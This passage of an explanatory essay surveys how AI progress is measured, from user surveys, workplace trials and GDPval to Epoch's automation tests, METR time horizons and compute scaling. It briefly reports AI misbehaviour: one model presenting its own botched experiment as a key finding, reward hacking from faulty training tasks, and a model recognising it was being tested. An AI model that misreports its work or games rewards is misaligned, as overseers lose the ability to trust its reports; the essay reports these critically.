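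The near-tie is weak evidence that users rate the chatbots equally, because only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek. Claude's true average among such users could plausibly be from 3.50 to 4.10, so the survey could not reliably detect a moderate difference. More than 80% of respondents used at least two chatbots, which suggests they could compare products and had little trouble switching.

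The gap was much larger between groups of people rating the same product. Those who had started with ChatGPT gave it 4.16, while those who had used another chatbot first gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later chatbots against the first one they knew. Alternatively, people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have already stopped using it. In either case, a satisfaction score partly reflects the user's history with chatbots.

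The survey also asked about frustrations. Of 170 answers, 38 mentioned made-up facts or sources and 26 mentioned refusals or other restrictions. Only five mentioned flattery, though OpenAI had withdrawn an update because of it a few months earlier. People may mind flattery less than errors, but they are also less likely to notice it.

MeasuringU, an American company that studies how easy products are to use, relies on standard questionnaires, mainly the System Usability Scale (SUS). The SUS has ten statements, half favourable and half unfavourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use" and "I found the system unnecessarily complex". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The score for a favourable statement is the rating minus 1, and the score for an unfavourable one is 5 minus the rating. The total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100. The average for more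 than 500 products is 68.

It also calculates a Net Promoter Score. People rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a product, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. If 50% answer 9 or 10 and 20% answer 6 or less, the score is 30.

In early 2025, Lewis and Sauro's *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)* reported results from 153 American users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three products scored above average on the System Usability Scale (SUS) and had similar Net Promoter Scores, from 39 to 43. Users rated each product higher for ease of use than for usefulness, which fits the explanation that ChatGPT's makers gave for its success.

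MeasuringU repeated the study in May 2026 with 420 American users and added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Scott reports in *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat* that the four products were again close on usability, with SUS scores within 3.1 points of each other. But Claude's Net Promoter Score was 28 and ChatGPT's was 7. Both had fallen since 2025, so people had become less willing to recommend them even as the models improved. Rising expectations could explain this, as they seem to explain the growing number of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena.

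The 21-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT has a margin of error of roughly 20 points if each product had about 105 respondents. In the 2025 study, Claude's users also did more of the ten technical activities on a checklist, averaging 7.0, compared with 5.8 for Gemini's users and 4.7 for ChatGPT's. A skilled user may get better answers from the same model, so the scores may reflect differences between the users as well as the models.

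Surveys have ranked AI products in different orders. The table gives results for the same three products on three different scales. The last row comes from *AI Platforms* (2026), the first such results from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI).

| Survey | Scale | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 153 US users | Ease and usefulness, 0–100 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
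| Late 2025, users of technology forums | Satisfaction, 1–5 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.51 |
| March 2026, US customer index | Satisfaction, 0–100 | 73 | 73 | 76 |

The polling company YouGov ranked Claude first and Gemini second for user satisfaction between March and July 2026, with net scores of 56.2 and 46.5, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. YouGov included former users, whom the other surveys may have missed. ChatGPT was still the most popular product. In July, YouGov found that 33.7% of recent users in the US preferred it to any other AI tool, while 18.2% preferred Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*.

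### Trials at work

To find out whether AI changes what people get done, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could estimate this because a large software company introduced an AI assistant for its customer support staff in stages. The assistant, built on GPT-3, read the chat between a customer and a support agent and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore.

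The economists compared how much agents' output changed after they got the assistant with how much it changed over the same period for agents who didn't have it yet. Suppose agents with the assistant go from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while those without it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated effect is 0.3 an hour, because some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

Among 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most in both speed and quality. An earlier version of the paper put their gain at 34%. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The model had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it was probably passing on their methods to the others.

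The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so the two groups may have differed in ways the economists could not correct for. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang avoided that problem in 2023 by randomly assigning 453 professionals to do writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time. Graders from the same professions rated their work 18% higher, without knowing who had used it. Weaker writers again gained the most. The tasks took about half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular company or client, so they were easier for an AI than much office work.

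METR, the evaluator that later reviewed Anthropic's risk report, studied a harder case in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, each typically taking about two hours. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

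The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had done so by 20%. Economists and machine learning specialists had predicted that it would cut the time by nearly 40%.

METR studied so few programmers that its estimate of the slowdown ranged from 2% to 39%. The programmers' own mistake is harder to dismiss, because they were experts judging their daily work and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Time spent waiting for a model or correcting its code may feel shorter than time spent typing. This casts serious doubt on any survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them, and on estimates of how much money people would accept to give it up.

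The two workplace studies are consistent. The support agents who gained most were new and could use what others knew, while the most skilled agents gained little. METR's programmers were more like the skilled agents, because they knew their code better than any model did. Neither study is strong evidence about today's models, which are far better at programming than those of early 2025.

To update its result, METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published early results in February 2026. For programmers from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

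METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI, and these were likely to be the tasks on which it helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to define the time spent on each task. METR concluded that AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026 but that its data were poor evidence of how much, and it began redesigning the experiment.

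### GDPval and the choice of tasks

A benchmark of real work avoids this difficulty because nobody has to give anything up. OpenAI published one, GDPval, in September 2025. It took the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, then chose the occupations in each that have the highest total wages and are done mainly at a computer. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and estate agents.

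Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. A typical task comes with reference files and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a care plan for a patient or a spreadsheet. Each task would take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's work as better, as good or worse.

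The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Because ties count fully, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. For example, it would score 55% if a tenth of comparisons were ties and it won half of the rest. The best model in the first tests, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

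The grading is expensive and somewhat unreliable. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and an automatic grader that OpenAI built agreed with experts 66% of the time. A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures for OpenAI classed about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

GDPval's paper includes a simple way to turn a win rate into time saved. Suppose a worker has the model try a task, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

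T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Suppose a task would take a worker seven hours alone, the model takes almost no time to attempt it, and checking the output takes two hours. If the output isn't good enough, the worker then does the task alone. With a 40% chance that the output is good enough, the expected time is 2 + 0.6 × 7, or 6.2 hours, which saves only 11%. With an 83% chance, it is about 3.2 hours, which saves more than half. If the chance is below about 29%, using the model wastes time. The calculation assumes that the worker catches every bad result, and the studies of human raters give little reason to count on that.

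The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The model gets all the files and clear instructions at the start, and makes one attempt. It doesn't have to find out what a client really wants or respond to criticism of a draft.

The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. In October 2025, a month after GDPval, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reported on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 complete freelance projects. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them, while the best model on GDPval nearly matched professionals. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the quality a client would accept and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as missing files and truncated videos. All these agents are more than a year old, but the two tests covered the same generation of AI, so most of the gap must come from the tasks and the standard of success.

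The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to how GDPval chooses what to test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that AI companies will earn most of their money in a few fields where the best models are worth a high price, so a test of progress should concentrate on those fields. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched in early November 2026. This is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but it would be a poor guide to how much AI can help an ordinary office worker, which GDPval comes closer to measuring.

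Scores on other professional tests fall in between. In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, 75.5%, on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* for investment banking, law and consulting work that takes several hours. Mercor also recruits experts to help AI companies train their models, so its customers may have trained on similar work.

### HealthBench and the limits of a good answer

People especially need chatbots to be right about health, and multiple-choice exams don't resemble the questions a worried person asks. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, evaluates replies in 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries. Most of the conversations were artificial, generated with the help of language models. Some of the others came from doctors trying to find models' weaknesses.

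Each conversation has its own list of criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 checks the model's reply against each one. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a user says that a neighbour has collapsed. A reply might earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for explaining how to check the neighbour's breathing. It might miss 5 more by not asking about a defibrillator, and lose 6 for recommending a drink of water. The reply would then score 9 points out of a possible 20, or 45%.

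GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on whether a reply met a criterion about as often as doctors agreed with one another. When the benchmark launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. GPT-5 later scored 46.2% on the 1,000 hardest conversations, up from 31.6% for o3. Doctors who were allowed to edit the models' replies could improve on those from September 2024 models, but not on those from April 2025 models.

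Even correct medical advice helps only if the patient uses it well. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, who read descriptions of medical problems and had to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. Three language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions.

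The models in that trial, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. Newer ones are more likely to ask for missing information, which HealthBench rewards. But HealthBench grades a single reply to a prewritten conversation, so a model's score could improve much more than its ability to help real patients.

### Nearly finished work

Benchmarks like HealthBench give partial credit, which can make a model look closer to doing a job than it is. In December 2026 Rox, a company that sells AI software to sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most leading models scored between 85% and 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). Rox has a commercial interest in the subject, but such a gap is unsurprising. If a model has an independent 88% chance of meeting each of a task's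 ten requirements, it meets all ten only 28% of the time.

Epoch AI has studied this gap using its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to get the best AI agents to do his job, an attempt he described in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed every task. Epoch then extended the test to work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and had people grade the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

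*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each in October 2026. It still calls this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35% may be the hardest part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities.

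The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart crammed with information, while a human designer made a simple one. But it had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test informative, but the average score then leaves out some of their progress.

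Epoch published another round on 17 November, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

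Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, yet the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The index had matched the results on Epoch's work more closely in the October round. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. The two models also tied on Epoch's work.

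A 17-point difference between models with similar benchmark scores would matter to anyone choosing between them, but it comes from a handful of tasks at one small research organisation with its own tastes. Other employers might find the opposite. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their professional tasks, though they considered it bad at software engineering. Epoch's test also can't show how much time a draft that meets 82% of the requirements would save. To measure that, Epoch's staff would have to time themselves doing some of their tasks with the models and some without.

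## Did benchmarks and scale lose their importance?

Epoch AI's results show how badly a buyer could choose by relying on a benchmark index. Yet developers still announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, and they spend more on computing power every year. Both are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT changed what the field regards as success, and OpenAI was doing both within months of releasing ChatGPT.

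### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT contained no benchmark scores. Three and a half months later, on 14 March 2023, the company announced GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts exams written for people first. Its abstract mentions the bar exam, which most American law graduates have to pass before they can practise. The table shows roughly what percentile the two models would have reached among human candidates.

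| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 10th | 90th |
| Law school admission test | 40th | 88th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| Graduate admission test, writing | 54th | 54th |
| School exam in English literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Competitive programming | Below 5th | Below 5th |

GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on the writing test or the literature exam, although writing is one of the main things people use ChatGPT for. Yet when raters compared the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from OpenAI's users, they preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. The exam scores and the raters' preferences evidently reflected different improvements.

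OpenAI also compared GPT-4's multiple-choice exam results before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so the training that made GPT-4 pleasant to use contributed almost nothing to the exam scores OpenAI advertised. RLHF did make the model much better at rejecting common misconceptions on TruthfulQA, but it also made the model's calibration, which had been good, much worse.

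Outsiders found the exam results hard to check because OpenAI did not publish its exam data. In a small independent test reported in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points on a university exam, about as many as the average student and 3.5 more than GPT-3.5. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than a jump from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

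The report's other theme is scale. OpenAI could not afford to train GPT-4 repeatedly to find the best settings, so it wanted to know the result of the full run in advance. It fitted a curve to small models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computation used in training, and c is the loss that remains even with unlimited computation. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, but the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

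Earlier scaling laws could not predict benchmark scores. OpenAI managed it for most of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by using a different quantity:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Suppose ten times the computation halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. A typical pass rate of 10% would then rise to 32%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to 56%. The predictions for GPT-4 came from models that used at most a thousandth of its computation. They were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones.

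OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how much computation it used to train the model, citing competition and safety. Parameter counts had been a public measure of progress since GPT-3, but after GPT-4 outsiders often had to estimate them. Scale was still central to how OpenAI built its models.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, on 27 February 2025 and promoted it for natural conversation, good writing and "emotional intelligence". Sam Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If conversation had replaced benchmarks as the standard of success, GPT-4.5 should have done well.

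GPT-4.5 mostly did well when people compared its answers with those of other models. It took first place on Chatbot Arena within days of its release, and OpenAI's own testers preferred it to GPT-4o in 57% of comparisons on everyday questions and 63% on professional ones. But when Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, posted five pairs of answers on X without saying which model had written which, most voters preferred the older model's answer in four of the five.

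Understanding AI argues that GPT-4.5 was the model everyone had expected to be GPT-5, and that OpenAI gave it a lesser name because its performance was so disappointing. GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. That was more than GPT-4o's 9.3%, but well below the 87.3% solved by o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier. GPT-4.5 also cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o for the same input.

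In April OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and it did so in July, less than five months after the release. Subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan could use it for longer. The price alone might explain the withdrawal, since few companies would pay 30 times as much for answers that people prefer 57% of the time. Still, GPT-4.5 disappointed the industry even though it led the main preference ranking, because people expected a model that size to do much better on tests.

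### Answers that a computer can check

O3-mini is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI announced the first such model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, and published the method.

RLHF relies on a reward model to predict what people will like. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's final answer against it instead. For a programming task, the program can run the code against tests. In the simplest case, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward on problems the model has not seen is then also a benchmark score, so developers can use the same check to train a model and to grade it.

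DeepSeek had the model answer each question several times and calculated how each answer compared with the rest of its group:

A = (r − average of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward for one answer. If four of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 16 are right, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need a constant supply of harder training problems, for much the same reason they need new benchmarks when old ones become saturated.

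A version called R1-Zero learned in this way without any human demonstrations, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To turn it into a usable assistant, DeepSeek added examples of readable answers and, for general requests, rewards based on human preferences. Checkable answers drove R1's gains in mathematics and programming, but human preferences still shaped how it wrote.

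Figures published in December 2026 show how much this kind of training can add. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss at the end of pretraining doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post, gives these results for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

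| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the other models and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, so larger-scale pretraining was still working. But o1 scored over 15 points above GPT-4o with the same pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet similarly rose from 130 to 140.5 on the index while their loss hardly changed.

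Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. OpenAI announced o1 that September, so reasoning models may not explain the start of the acceleration. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The researchers warn that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

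Goodhart's law also applies to checkable rewards. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of automatically scored tasks, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that intensive training on even one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the goal. He links some recent alignment incidents to such faulty tasks.

### Longer tasks

Models trained on checkable problems soon exhaust tests made of them, so evaluators have looked for measures with more room at the top. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR records how long people take on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

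P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again turns a number into a probability. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. Suppose β is 0.6 with logarithms to base 2. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then complete four-hour tasks 65% of the time, tasks of about an hour and a half 80% of the time, and one-hour tasks 86% of the time.

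The estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) show how fast horizons grew.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

A time horizon can keep growing as long as METR has longer tasks, whereas a percentage score stops at 100. Hours of human work also mean more to most people than a score on MMLU. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often researchers, engineers and businesspeople share METR's chart as evidence of rapid progress, so one of the best-known charts about AI now comes from a benchmark.

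The choice of tasks still affects the results. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for an early GPT-4 fell by 57%. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although METR based both figures on mostly the same models. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the other times were estimates. By March the test was nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

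METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The researchers also tested models on work that requires judgement, and the models were weaker at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

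The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart misleads people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he extrapolated from benchmark scores to estimate that the best models of September should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. He calculates that this is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI. When he compared the extrapolation with company data for the same models, the gap was still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

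The 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Some of the tasks in company data may also be impossible for anyone, which would make an 80% success rate hard to reach, but such tasks are unlikely to be the only cause of a gap this large. METR has to choose tasks with clear instructions and a way to score the result, and office work often lacks both.

### Unfamiliar games and open problems

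ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks. The model plays small interactive games and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Memorised facts are little help. When the organisation ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%.

In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a run that ARC Prize verified. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, below Claude Fable 5.2's 79%, so the choice of setup changed which model came first. If one accepts the adapted setup, a model matched people on ARC-AGI-3 after eight months, compared with about nineteen months for SuperGLUE.

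A model cannot have memorised the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. In November mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

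These results are much stronger evidence of ability than a high exam score, but they are a poor way to rank models. A later model may have read the published proof, and nobody can repeat the original test. It can also be hard to tell how much the model contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

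### Benchmarks and their critics in 2026

The older kind of benchmark is still in use despite much criticism. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) observe that wider awareness of the flaws does not seem to have made benchmarks less important, particularly in advertising. They say this is because benchmarks are part of how the field works and nobody has a better alternative yet.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a disputed definition of the quality they were supposed to measure, or didn't define it. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Raji and colleagues had made the same complaint in 2021, before hundreds of millions of people used these models.

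Branford and Kraft also describe how money can compromise a good test. With funding from OpenAI, Epoch AI paid expert mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The public did not know about this funding when OpenAI advertised o3's score on the test in December 2024. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not prove that OpenAI did so, but outsiders had no way to check. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

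In *Position*, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez makes a related complaint about academic research, arguing that researchers still judge most experimental work by a single number on a well-known test. When they change the model, the data and the amount of computation together, they can't tell from a higher score which change helped. He adds that reviewers often mistake size and complexity for depth, which favours large laboratories. He would prefer researchers to state an idea, predict its effect on a model, and run the smallest experiment that could detect that effect.

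Both papers rely on examples, so they can't show how common these habits are. But in 2026 they describe what 88% of the language researchers surveyed in May and June 2022 complained about, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't end the reliance on benchmarks. Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders away. Models that had been improving on mathematics tests went on to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so at least some of the rising scores reflected real ability.

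### How much depends on computation?

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew more than fourfold a year on average. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and about $400 billion in 2025. Data centres account for much of the increase, though not all of the spending was for AI.

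The largest training run no longer always produces the best model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which get more from the same computation. He still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

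Epoch AI separates the two causes statistically by combining benchmark results with data on how much computation went into each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that took this approach, estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce one year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next.

A smaller experiment found slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. They studied only pretraining, with public methods and training runs of at most 10^19 operations, so they would have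 missed gains from reinforcement learning and from companies' secret methods.

Patel and Han also explain why one can't neatly divide the credit between methods and scale. Many design improvements did little for small models but stopped large training runs from failing or becoming too slow. Without these improvements, companies could not have used the extra computation.

This matters for regulation because California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their strictest rules on AI models. Most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it, and since June Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25.

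On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using a different measure, pretraining loss, to help decide when to stop scaling up models. Companies would agree on levels of loss and not go below each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan and his colleagues had used loss in 2020 to plan larger models. It summarises many abilities in one number, doesn't saturate like a benchmark, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

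Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining. To make a model look worse on a broad set of benchmarks, a company would usually have to sell a worse product or lie.

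He also fears that companies would compensate with more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. 机器之心 notes that Kaplan considers this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He proposes that companies keep using loss as an early warning, alongside a benchmark index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research the models do.
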